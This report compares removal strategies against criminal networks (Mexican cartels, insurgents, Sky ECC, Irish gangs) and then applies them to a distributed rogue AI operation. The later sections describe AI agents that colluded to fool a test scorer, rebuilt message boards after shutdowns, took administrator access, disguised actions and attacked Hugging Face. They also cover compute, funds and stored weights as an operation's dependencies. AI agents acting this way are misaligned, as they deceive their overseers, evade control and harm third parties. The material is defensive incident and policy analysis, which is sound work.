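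However, all five captures took place between August 2007 and December 2008, as violence was rising nationally. Calderón and colleagues cite research suggesting that cocaine seizures in Colombia raised prices and gave Mexican cartels more to fight over, which would have affected cartel territory far more than the rest of the country. Lindo and Padilla-Romo allow violence to change differently in cartel areas after the war began, but they treat the second year onwards as one period, so their adjustment can't fully remove the effect of a pressure that kept growing.

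The two studies also differ on rank, since three of the five "kingpins" in the working paper were lieutenants, whose removal had no clear local effect in the other study. This may be partly because the estimated effect of a first capture includes the effects of all later captures. The 60–80% estimate is then closer to the effect of starting a campaign against a cartel than to that of one arrest. Although they use different comparison groups, both studies still find more killing after a capture, which is reasonably good evidence that captures made violence worse.

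### Why a weaker cartel can bring more killing

Calderón and colleagues describe several ways a capture could lead to violence. Deputies may fight over the vacant position, and rival cartels may attack while the organisation is weak.

Suppose a smuggling route is worth 100 to whichever cartel controls it, and a war over it would cost a rival cartel 40. If the rival has a 20% chance of winning, its expected gain is 20, less than the cost of the war, so it leaves the route alone. If the arrest of the controlling cartel's leader raises that chance to 60%, the expected gain rises to 60 and an attack becomes worthwhile. The two cartels could avoid a war by sharing the route, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement and no court will enforce it.

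The value of the territory seems to affect how much violence follows a leader's removal. In neighbouring municipalities with a port, an airport, a border crossing or a similar facility, the researchers' coefficients imply that drug-related deaths rose by about 86% in the six months after a removal, based on the government's tally. The estimated increase is smaller when based on death certificates, and could be due to chance.

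A capture can also break a chain of command. Leaders may restrain local crews from preying on residents, since the leaders' profits come from moving drugs over long distances. Without orders or shipments from above, a crew may turn to kidnapping and extortion. This could explain why killings of people other than young men rose by about 30% in neighbouring municipalities, but only in the second half-year. Finally, a cartel may respond by attacking the state. Deaths in clashes with the state made up less than 10% of the government's tally, too few for the researchers to test this.

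The homicide rate is a poor measure of a criminal group's strength. Killings may rise because a cartel has become too weak to deter its rivals, and they may be low where one group has no serious competitors. *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, an article on Mexican traffickers, predicts that removing leaders will weaken criminal groups and briefly reduce violence before the groups fragment. The Mexican estimates show no such drop, though a six-month average could hide one lasting a few weeks.

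In the hierarchy that Calderón and colleagues describe, lieutenants connect the leader to the heads of local crews, which makes them brokers within the organisation however many direct ties they have. Local killings did not clearly increase after lieutenants were removed, so when choosing between hubs and brokers, targeting brokers like these may be less dangerous. But the study did not measure drug shipments or the cartels' cohesion, so it can't show whether losing a lieutenant damaged a cartel more or less than losing its leader.

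### More arrests or fewer recruits

Cartels in Mexico have lost thousands of members a year without shrinking. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, explain this with a model of 150 cartels. The size of cartel i, written Cᵢ, changes at the rate

ρCᵢ − ηCᵢ/C − θ Σⱼ CᵢCⱼSᵢⱼ − ωCᵢ²,

where C is the combined size of all the cartels. The first term is recruitment, which grows with the cartel. The next is arrests, which cartels share in proportion to their size. The sum covers deaths in fights with each other cartel j, where Sᵢⱼ depends on how many states the two contest and how many allies cartel i has. The last term represents members who leave as a large organisation becomes unstable.

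Nobody publishes figures on cartel membership, so the researchers inferred it from losses, assuming that 10% of homicide victims and missing people, and 5% of people imprisoned, were cartel members. On these assumptions, the cartels grew from 115,000 members in 2012 to about 175,000 in 2022. In 2021 they recruited 19,300 people and lost 6,500 to fighting and 5,700 to arrest.

The researchers then projected the number of members and weekly deaths to 2027.

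| Policy from 2022 | Change in deaths by 2027 | Change in members by 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Current trends continue | +40% | +26% |
| Arrests double | +8% | +6% |
| Recruitment halves | −25% | −11% |

In this model, doubling arrests leads to about 23% fewer deaths and 16% fewer cartel members in 2027 than if current trends continue, but both still rise from their 2022 levels. The abstract's claim that more arrests lead to more homicides and more cartel members is therefore true only in comparison with 2022.

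Some of prevention's advantage also comes from comparing a larger intervention with a smaller one. Based on the 2021 figures, doubling arrests removes an extra 5,700 people a year, while halving recruitment keeps out about 9,650. The model doesn't include costs, so it can't show which policy would achieve more for the same money. It also can't show whether any programme could halve recruitment.

Rojas (2023) points out in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law* that a government could pursue both policies at once, contrary to the claim that reducing recruitment is "the only way". Rojas also objects that the model needs 22,350 values for conflicts between pairs of cartels, all derived from incomplete records of rivalries and alliances that change over time.

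A more basic problem is that we can't work out the cartels' total size from records of arrests and deaths, though we might be able to work out how many recruits are needed to replace those losses. If we add up all the cartels and ignore the small instability term, annual growth is recruits minus arrests and deaths. A recruitment rate of 1% among 100,000 members produces the same number of recruits as 2% among 50,000. The estimate of 175,000 therefore depends on the starting figure of 115,000, for which Rojas finds no real justification. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues varied their assumptions and got totals between 160,000 and 185,000, but they tested only modest changes.

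The assumed share of imprisoned people who are cartel members affects the ranking of the two policies less than it affects the total. With the same deaths and growth as in 2021, halving recruitment would still have the larger effect in the first year unless cartels were losing more than about 13,600 members a year to prison. Cartel members would then make up about 12% of people imprisoned, instead of the assumed 5%. The 5% is a guess, so a share that high can't be ruled out.

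For choosing targets, the model's larger limitation is that its cartel members are interchangeable, so an arrest cannot remove a leader, start a succession fight or split a cartel. Deaths in the model depend on the sizes of rival groups, so arrests reduce violence by making those groups smaller. The studies of captured leaders found that captures increased violence. The model is more useful for explaining why ordinary arrests don't exhaust a cartel than for testing the effects of arresting particular people.

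### Militant groups that lose their leaders

Researchers on terrorism and insurgency call capturing or killing a leader "decapitation" and have disagreed about whether it works. Jordan found in 2009 that terrorist groups rarely collapsed after losing leaders, and called the practice "a misguided strategy". Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about insurgencies.

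Selection could produce a disagreement like this. Suppose there are 100 weak groups and 100 resilient ones, and losing a leader makes any group 15 percentage points more likely to end. Governments concentrate on the resilient groups because they are the greater threat.

| | Weak groups that end | Resilient groups that end | All groups that end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader removed | 15 of 20 (75%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 35% |
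| Leader not removed | 48 of 80 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 50% |

A researcher who compared the totals would conclude that removing leaders helps groups survive, although it harms every kind of group in the example. Bias can also make removal look more effective than it is, if leaders tend to be removed when a group is already disintegrating and its members have begun to inform.

Johnston tried to avoid both biases by comparing successful attempts on leaders with failed ones. A government that tries to kill a leader has already chosen the target and the time, and whether the attempt succeeds often depends on luck. In 1996, Russian agents allegedly hid explosives in a car that was due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but his itinerary changed and he travelled in a different car.

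The data cover 90 campaigns against insurgents between 1975 and 2003, with 118 attempts to remove top leaders, of which 46 succeeded. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in the year of a successful attempt than in the year of a failed one, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These effects are large, since only about 9% of campaigns ended in a typical year. Johnston also found fewer insurgent attacks and less intense violence after successful attempts.

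Success did not depend on luck alone, since raids removed the leader in 64% of cases and bombs in 29%. A government that can raid a leader's compound may already be winning, but the estimates hardly changed when Johnston accounted for the type of attempt. Successful and failed attempts also took place in similar countries and terrain, although the countries where attempts succeeded tended to have larger populations.

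Reviewing Johnston's study in *Article Review 15*, Jordan (2012) objected that a failed attempt to remove a leader is not the same as leaving the leader alone. A failed strike may kill civilians and bring in recruits, or teach the group to protect itself better. If so, the difference in outcomes between successful and failed attempts partly reflects the harm done by failure. A government deciding whether to try at all needs to weigh the benefit of success against that harm, especially since 61% of the attempts in Johnston's data failed.

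Jordan also argued that Johnston had studied a different population. Many datasets on terrorism include only groups that attack civilians, but Johnston did not require this. Johnston counted only removals of top leaders, who may matter more in insurgencies, and his data ended in 2003. Jordan noted that many later removals did not destroy or substantially weaken the group. The choice of cases is therefore a plausible reason for the disagreement, but probably not the only one.

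Another 2012 study, by Price, examined 207 terrorist groups between 1970 and 2008. Jordan reports that groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times more likely to end than groups that had not. But only about 30% of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years, and Jordan doubts that a collapse ten years later has much to do with the leader's removal. Jordan and Price both found that decapitation had little effect on groups more than 20 years old. Johnston, however, found that it may work better in older campaigns, but he divided campaigns at ten years, which could have hidden a change at 20. The Belfer Center's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, a summary of Price's work, recommends acting early.

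Price argues that terrorist groups have trouble replacing leaders because their members follow a person and a cause, while groups built on profit can attract a successor with money. Jordan replies that some terrorist groups also pay their members or run themselves as bureaucracies. The distinction between cause and profit could still help explain why removing leaders appears to reduce violence in insurgencies but increase it in Mexico. A defeated cartel leaves rivals a profitable smuggling route to take over, while a defeated insurgency may leave them nothing.

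Differences in how researchers measure violence may also explain part of the contrast. Johnston measures violence by particular insurgent groups, so he could miss attacks by a new faction. The Mexican studies count killings in a place, whoever commits them. After losing its leader, a cartel could kill fewer people while total killings rose because its rivals and former members killed more.

### Encrypted phones as a shared hub

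Criminals who have never met may still depend on the same messaging service. If a network map included machines as well as people, the service would be tied to every user and lie on every path between them, making it both a hub and a broker. Police can attack it by shutting it down or by reading the messages sent through it.

European police decrypted traffic on EncroChat, an encrypted messaging system, in 2020. According to *Evaluating Cocaine Market Interventions* (Collins, Glantz and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's MASIF monitoring project, many of its users moved to a competitor, Sky ECC, which they thought was safer. By 2021, Sky ECC had about 170,000 users, more than a fifth of them in Belgium and the Netherlands.

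Belgian, Dutch and French police broke into Sky ECC in mid-February 2021 and read messages for several weeks before making arrests. They intercepted over a billion messages from 70,000 phones. On 9 March they carried out hundreds of raids, arrested about 80 people and seized 17 tonnes of cocaine in Belgium. The stored messages led to new cases long after the service had lost its users. By March 2024, Belgian courts had convicted 1,093 people, and another trial ended in October with 129 defendants convicted.

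Most of this success came from the messages, because shutting down Sky ECC alone would have cut off a means of contact but produced little evidence. The operation also shows how a shared hub changes the trade-off between efficiency and security. Encryption protected each user against an ordinary wiretap, but with so many users on one service, a single breach exposed tens of thousands of phones.

Traffickers soon regrouped on other services, and police have since broken into several of these too, including Ghost and Matrix. The replacements were smaller; Ghost, for example, had only four active users in Italy. Spreading out limits what police can learn from any one breach. It may also make coordination harder, since people on different services can't easily reach one another, but the evaluation does not measure this effect.

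Online drug markets can also reappear under new management. The FBI closed the original Silk Road in October 2013, and a second site with the same name opened the following month. The simulation of Silk Road 3.1 left out this kind of migration to a replacement site.

### The cocaine trade after Sky ECC

Collins and colleagues report that cocaine prices fell and purity rose after the operation, whereas a shortage should have had the opposite effect. The wholesale price in Belgium fell from €25,000–35,000 a kilo in 2021 to €24,000–26,000 in 2024. Across the European Union's drug-checking services, the share of cocaine samples that were at least 80% pure rose from 50% in the first half of 2022 to 55% a year later. Cocaine traces in wastewater, a measure of consumption, increased in 49 of 72 European cities in 2023 and fell in ten.

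Belgium and the Netherlands differed from the rest of Europe. Brussels and Antwerp had the largest and third-largest falls in cocaine traces of any city in the 2023 study. Belgian customs, mostly at the port of Antwerp, seized 44 tonnes in 2024, down from 121 tonnes the year before. The number of seizures rose from 123 to 134, so the average seizure fell from about one tonne to a third of a tonne. Meanwhile, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom reported record seizures in 2024.

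Collins and colleagues interpret this as displacement: traffickers sent smaller loads, used less protected ports and hid the drugs more carefully. This is plausible, and the officials they interviewed described the same changes. But Belgian seizures fell three years after the raids, following several record years, and Belgium and the Netherlands had also strengthened security at Antwerp and Rotterdam with more guards and scanners. The data can't separate the effect of the Sky ECC raids from the effect of this added security.

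The evidence on violence is weaker still. Collins and colleagues suggest that displaced trafficking may have contributed to violence elsewhere, but they have no comparison to test this. Belgium recorded 20% more killings in 2022 than in 2021, but only a small share of killings there are directly connected to drug gangs. In Valencia, Spain's main port of entry for cocaine, homicides had been rising since 2015, well before the operation.

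### How strong is the finding of no lasting effect?

Collins and colleagues found no demonstrable lasting effect on drug markets in any of the evaluation's six cases. Besides Sky ECC, the cases were police action against gangs in Ireland and in Cape Town, the break-up of the Beltrán-Leyva cartel in Mexico, the dissolution of the FARC guerrillas in Colombia, and reduced policing in Rio de Janeiro during the COVID-19 pandemic.

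The cases were chosen to be very different. The reasoning is that if markets recover both in a rich country with strong police and in a poor one with weak police, recovery probably doesn't depend on local conditions. This is a fair reason to expect the pattern elsewhere, but it doesn't establish what would have happened in each case without the intervention, because no case has a comparable market that was left alone. The Mexican studies of captured leaders are stronger on this point, although they measure killings rather than drug sales.

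The lack of a comparison matters most when a market is growing. Suppose Europe's cocaine imports would have risen by 30% without the Sky ECC operation and rose by 20% with it. Prices could still have fallen and consumption risen, and the evaluation would have found no effect. "No demonstrable effect" therefore rules out a large and lasting shortage, but not a modest reduction in growth. The Sky ECC case also covers less than four years, which Collins and colleagues acknowledge is too short to judge long-term results.

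Some of the indicators are also unreliable. Seizures depend on where police look, so they can rise because trafficking has increased or because police have better information. The evaluation notes this problem and relies more on prices, purity and wastewater. Those measures agree with one another across Europe, which makes the finding more credible. Collins and colleagues also cite a 2014 review by Pollack and Reuter that found no demonstrable effect of extra enforcement on drug prices. The conclusion is well supported for large, established markets, but the evaluation acknowledges that enforcement may prevent or delay the growth of new ones.

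### Why the trade outlives the group

When police remove a group that supplies a tenth of a city's cocaine, its customers and the growers abroad remain. If rivals replace nine-tenths of the lost supply within a few months, the market is only 1% smaller. A temporary shortage can speed up the replacement by raising prices. Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* similarly argues that in such a lucrative trade, a leader's fall creates opportunities for people inside and outside the cartel.

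After the journalist Veronica Guerin was murdered in Ireland in 1996, an intense police effort brought down the Gilligan gang, which had controlled much of the country's drug trade. Other criminals then competed for the business. Recorded offences of selling and supplying drugs rose by almost 200% between 2000 and 2020. That increase partly reflects police activity, but cocaine and heroin also became cheaper, which is hard to explain if supply was shrinking.

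One of the successor groups broke apart because of police action. In March 2000, Dublin police arrested three of its members in a hotel where they were preparing drugs, but charged only two. Earlier seizures had already strained relations, and members began to suspect an informer. The gang split into two factions, whose feud killed 14 people over the next 12 years. Both factions still found recruits easily.

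In Limerick, by contrast, violence fell after police sent many members of the city's feuding gangs to prison for long terms. Collins and colleagues found no evidence that the city's drug supply also fell significantly. Weakening a group therefore risks more violence but does not always cause it. The outcomes may have differed because the Limerick operation removed many members of the feuding gangs, while the Dublin arrests left most of a suspicious gang free to fight.

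Destroying a group is most likely to shrink its market if the group controls something that others can't quickly obtain. In the Naples simulations, that was the traffickers' access to bulk cocaine. Europe's cocaine market has many importers, ports and messaging services, so if one is lost, the others can expand.

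## Which positions to hit in a distributed rogue AI operation

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another began exchanging messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave the agents' messages and records to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the agents organised themselves.

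A distributed rogue AI operation consists of many AI agents pursuing an unauthorised goal across several machines or accounts. The July incident fits this definition, although the agents ran on OpenAI's computers. A more dangerous operation might rent or steal computers. Nobody has tested removal strategies on a real operation of either kind, so any ranking of targets has to be inferred from this incident, threat models and police action against botnets.

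### A board with 1,200 ties

OpenAI was testing whether the agents could break into pieces of software, each by one specified route. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the specified route. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They discovered that they all installed software from the same internal repository and could leave messages for one another there. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the repository. Most of the agents that joined the attack were looking for clues to how the scorer worked.

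The board was the closest thing the operation had to a hub. On an idealised map where the board is a node tied to each agent that used it, the board has 1,200 ties and lies between every pair of agents, or about 719,000 pairs. Each agent has one tie and a betweenness of zero. Deleting the board isolates every agent, whereas the other 1,199 stay connected if one agent is deleted. But if an analyst leaves the board off the map and ties together any two agents that could read each other's posts, the map becomes a complete graph with no weak point.

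Work assignments were more concentrated. METR estimates that one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 agents sampled at random had received work that originated with it. It would briefly rank near the top on a map of who gave work to whom, but its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became active.

It had also inherited the role from an earlier agent, which had set up the board. After meeting the newcomer, which had the same task and much more computation left to use, the earlier agent posted its notes for the newcomer and let it take over the research.

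Other agents led the attack itself. METR identified eleven leading coordinators, all of which had stopped by early 12 July, and the attack then lost momentum. The loss of these hubs may not explain the slowdown, since a large share of all the agents stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and the attack had revealed little about the scorer anyway. Some of the remaining agents carried on. On 13 July another agent was coordinating work on the board, and agents gained administrator access to the repository.

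### What came back after each removal

OpenAI had already closed one message board before the attack. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic caused an outage, it took the repository offline and revoked their credentials. The next day it switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were posting on a new board. That evening an agent that didn't know about this board created another, which became the main one.

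The agents may have rebuilt the board so quickly because of their training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, some of them had been trained while an earlier board existed. They could have learned to look for one, and wiping the board would not have removed that habit from the model. Another possible reason is that copies of a model tend to solve the same problem in the same way. Agents on the new board invented personal mailboxes at least twice within about five hours, apparently independently.

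The next return, on 19 July, was by agents running on a different internal model. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. A stored key works for whoever holds it, but a criminal group would struggle to recover this way because a newcomer who finds a dead trafficker's notebook still has to win the suppliers' trust.

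OpenAI's response from 20 July was much broader. The company stopped the test, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created and cut off most of their access to outside networks. By 23 July it had shut down the main model's family and locked its weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Six days later it found and shut down a version it had missed. These measures came too close together to tell from this incident which mattered most.

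### Copies that double and an account that doesn't

The number of agents removed is a poor measure of damage. Suppose an operation has 100 copies of a model doing equal work, and that they can double each day up to a limit of 100. If a defender shuts down 50, the operation is back to full strength after one day and has lost 50 copy-days of work, or half a day's normal output.

Suppose the defender instead closes a payment account that every copy needs in order to work, and the operation takes ten days to open another. All work stops until then, so the operation loses 1,000 copy-days.

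| What the defender removes | Days until full strength | Copy-days of work lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 copies | 1 | 50 |
| 90 copies | 4 | 250 |
| 99 copies | 7 | 573 |
| The shared payment account | 10 | 1,000 |

Closing one account does more damage than shutting down 99 of the 100 copies. Even shutting down all 100 might delay the operation by only about a week if someone can start a new copy from stored weights.

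The account's value as a target depends on the assumptions, though. If the operation has paid for a week's computing in advance, closing the account stops work for only three days, and if it has a spare account ready, work doesn't stop at all. It could also split into ten cells of ten copies, each with its own account. Closing one account would then prevent 100 copy-days of work, and the defender would have nine more to find. However, the cells would duplicate work and share discoveries more slowly, which is the efficiency/security trade-off again.

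A target that is hard to reach can still be worth pursuing. If an attempt to close the shared account has a one-in-ten chance of success, the operation loses 100 copy-days on average, twice as many as it would lose from a certain shutdown of 50 copies.

A defender can also win by shutting down copies, but only if it removes them faster than they multiply. Removing half of them every day keeps the operation at half strength for as long as the defender can keep it up. Removing 60% every day leaves 80 copies after the first regrowth, 64 after the second and about one after three weeks. If the copies can't multiply while the payment account is closed, shutting down 99 of them on the same day adds a week to the ten-day stoppage.

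### Seven possible targets

The same reasoning applies to other targets. The table compares them by how much work depends on each one, how long the operation would take to replace it, and whether a defender could find and lawfully reach it. The replacement time for message channels comes from an observed case, but the others are rough guesses.

| Target | What depends on it | Time to replace | Finding and lawfully reaching it |
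|---|---|---|---|
| Individual copies | A small share of the work each | Minutes to a day if computing is available | Easy on a cooperative host, hard on hidden machines |
| Coordinating agents | Some of the planning, often briefly | Hours | Possible from messages, but roles change quickly |
| Shared message channels | Most coordination and shared notes | About a day in July 2026 | Easy for whoever runs the service |
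| Computing accounts | Every copy they run | Hours to weeks | Providers can suspend them, but foreign ones may refuse |
| Funds | Everything the operation buys | Days to months | Banks and exchanges can freeze them, while privately held cryptocurrency is harder to seize |
| Stored weights | Every future copy of that model | No time if a spare exists, perhaps never if not | Easy for the developer, rarely complete once they spread |
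| Human helpers | Tasks that need a legal identity or physical presence | Days to months | Ordinary criminal investigation |

#### Computing and money

Computing accounts look like the best first target when a few of them support most of the copies. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly argues that defenders should contain an incident by attacking the infrastructure that AI systems depend on, including data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Gruetzemacher ranks measures by how much they disrupt everyone else. The mildest affect at most one data centre, more severe ones restrict networks and computing more widely, and the most severe shut down critical infrastructure such as power.

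The wider measures work only if authorities can reach the computers. Gruetzemacher warns that an operation may have spread to consumer devices, and that reaching machines in another country requires either cooperation or a violation of its sovereignty. In its 2024 threat model of rogue replication, METR describes agents that earn or steal money, acquire computing power and hide it in many separate clusters, and it finds no decisive barrier to this. Such an operation would resemble the ten cells with ten accounts more than the 100 copies with one account.

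The July agents didn't need money, because OpenAI paid for their computing. Their budgets had a similar role, since some agents could run for days and so could organise long projects. The earlier agent handed its work to the coordinator partly because the coordinator had a larger budget. A smaller limit on each run might therefore have done more to prevent long-lived coordinators than removing any one of them.

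Freezing funds could do the most lasting damage to an operation that has to fund itself. Nearly all the groups that failed in the Naples trafficking simulations failed for lack of money. The best target is probably a payment or cloud account that requires proof of identity, because copying the model doesn't provide the identity documents needed to open another account. This is a form of value-chain targeting, which looks for the step that is hardest to replace.

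#### Channels and coordinators

Closing a message channel disconnects the whole network at once, but agents can reconnect wherever they find another place to write. Although the July agents generally used one board, some also exchanged files through outside services. Users similarly move elsewhere when a platform closes, but the agents built their new platform themselves.

A closure does more lasting damage if it also destroys the operation's stored knowledge. The July agents sometimes lost recent work when their computing environments reset, and some backed up their notes on the board. Within minutes of arriving, a new agent could read what others had learned. Copying the board as evidence and then deleting it could force agents to repeat that work, but only if nothing useful remains elsewhere. On 19 July, useful material did remain elsewhere.

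The case for targeting coordinators is weaker. Agents that share a board can all contact one another, so they are largely substitutable in Sparrow's sense. The July coordinator stood out for its notes and its remaining budget, and it could post the notes for anyone to use. Removing it without warning might have done more damage than letting it retire gradually, but we can't tell from the incident how much more.

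Coordinators may be more useful as sources of information. They receive reports, assign tasks and track who is working on what, so a defender who reads their messages can find other agents, accounts and credentials. Defenders therefore have a reason to preserve a coordinator's records before shutting it down.

#### Weights and people

Every copy of a model needs its weights, but deleting one weights file will not stop the model if another exists. The developer of an unreleased model can lock its stored versions, although OpenAI took until 29 July to find every version in its main model's family. Once anyone can download a model, defenders cannot recall every copy. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, urge developers to adopt secure-by-design principles. Protecting weights before an incident is probably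 the most valuable way to apply them here, since afterwards defenders may never know whether they have found every copy.

Locking one model's weights may not be enough either, because an operation's goals, notes and credentials can pass to any model capable of using them. About 5% of the agents in the July attack ran on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents that regained access on 19 July ran on a third.

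Human helpers played no known part in the July attack. One agent considered emailing a researcher for access to a private dataset, then asked the other agents for permission because the email might amount to social engineering. METR reports that ethical constraints stopped the agents from pursuing this, although those constraints had not stopped most of the agents from attacking Hugging Face.

A rogue AI operation might need people to rent premises, move cash or pass identity checks. Findings about criminal networks apply most directly to these helpers, who take time to recruit, fear prison and may inform on one another. Tighter technical security could make them more important. Gruetzemacher describes work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater on systems that would force an AI to rely on riskier methods, such as persuading people. An arrested helper could reveal an account or a machine missing from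 every network map, but helpers who know only their own task may be as expendable as couriers.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Using copies of a model makes an operation more resilient. Unlike a trafficker's successor, a new copy already has the same skills as the one it replaces. The July agents also often understood one another's terse messages without further context, possibly because they ran on the same or similar models. Shared training may therefore partly serve the same role as kinship in a criminal group.

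The threat of removal may also deter agents less than it deters people. Several July agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chances of completing their task, because others would learn from the result. Arrests can make criminals withdraw or stop trusting one another, but an agent that accepts its own failure for the group's benefit has less reason to do either. Gruetzemacher argues that strong defences could still deter an AI system by making a takeover less certain to succeed. The July agents' behaviour is little evidence for or against deterrence, since nobody had threatened them with a crackdown.

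The agents did need some trust to coordinate. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, a few began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents posted the keys for verifying these signatures, though at least one appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. False or conflicting instructions could therefore disrupt an operation even if no agents were removed, but perhaps only until the agents learned to check who sent them.

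Other differences favour the defender. Hosted agents can all stop working when one company closes an account, whereas criminals don't. The halt on 12 July ended many agents' runs at once, including those of every leading coordinator of the attack. Copies may also share weaknesses, so a safeguard that stops one could stop them all, which is less likely with a group of people from different backgrounds.

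Agents on monitored systems also leave far better records than criminals do. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They took a sample of messages and traced well over 95% of them back to agents in their data.

But good records didn't lead to early detection. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents with it until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. There was also too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days and still expected to have missed some errors. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents disguised, though all the known cases were small tests.

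A list of hubs goes out of date sooner when agents change roles quickly. In Operation Cicala, traffickers' positions shifted over months, whereas the leading July coordinator lost most of its share of assignments in about two days. A defender who takes a week to rank the agents may be ranking runs that have already ended. Accounts, stored weights and computing contracts probably change more slowly, which is another reason to target them first.

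### What botnet takedowns add

The nearest technical precedent is a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, usually through command servers. Police can seize the servers, redirect the infected machines to police computers, remove the malicious software or arrest the people in charge. The servers, software and people roughly correspond to an AI operation's channels, copies and human helpers.

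Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malicious software, lost most of these at once. In January 2021 Europol announced that police from eight countries had taken over its infrastructure of several hundred servers. In April they used their control of the network to remove Emotet from infected computers. But its code survived, and it returned that November, about ten months after the takedown, at first through machines already infected by another botnet, TrickBot.

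Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, targeted several of these delivery services at once to make it harder to use one to restore another. Police took down over 100 servers, seized more than 2,000 domains and arrested four people. In May 2025 they took down about 300 more servers and issued warrants for 20 suspects. DanaBot, one of the 2025 targets, was active again by November 2025.

Botnet takedowns suggest that defenders should attack several dependencies at once and keep watching for the network to return. Closing a channel would probably be less effective against AI agents than against botnets, because an infected computer can use only the backup channels its programmers gave it, while the July agents devised new ones themselves. On the other hand, Emotet ran on its victims' computers at almost no cost to its operators. A capable AI model needs much more computing power, which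 is harder to obtain without paying for it or being noticed.

### When to strike and when to lift the pressure

Police read Sky ECC's messages for weeks before acting against its users, and a defender who finds a message board used by agents could do the same. The board would reveal members, stolen credentials and plans, but delaying action to read it could allow serious harm if an attack is under way. OpenAI reports that the July agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours. In such a case, it makes more sense to halt the agents immediately and study copies of their records afterwards.

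Halting rogue agents requires knowing whose they are. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that attributing the attack was a key need for shaping the international response. In July, Hugging Face could see an intruder on its systems and OpenAI had the intruder's records, but neither could identify the whole operation until they compared credentials. Companies would save time by agreeing in advance how to exchange such evidence.

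Defenders also have to keep up the pressure until they have found whatever could restart the operation. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an incident, from threat neutralisation, which removes the cause, and warns that ending containment too soon restores the original danger. A rogue system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices that restart when restrictions ease. The July agents did not do this, but when OpenAI first responded by restarting the tests with a new repository and some extra restrictions, agents still found another way to communicate. The new method was less obvious, which might look like the opacity that some models predict after an intervention, but OpenAI had also blocked some of the earlier routes.

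A defender who acts too late may have only very destructive options left. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States could in theory take alone against a system that had spread worldwide: damaging electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to destroy the system or compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer concludes that none is likely to be reliable. Exposing even a tenth of the Earth's land to a strong electromagnetic pulse could take about 150 detonations, and ordinary buildings would shield some of the equipment. Other countries might mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack.

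This pessimism doesn't extend to more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which Vermeer excludes. These are most likely to work in what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, the short period after a capable system escapes control but before it has backup infrastructure. The simulations of young drug groups also support acting early.

OpenAI had more warning than police usually get. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the repository to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. At that point, OpenAI could have stopped it with access only to its own machines. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face's machines.
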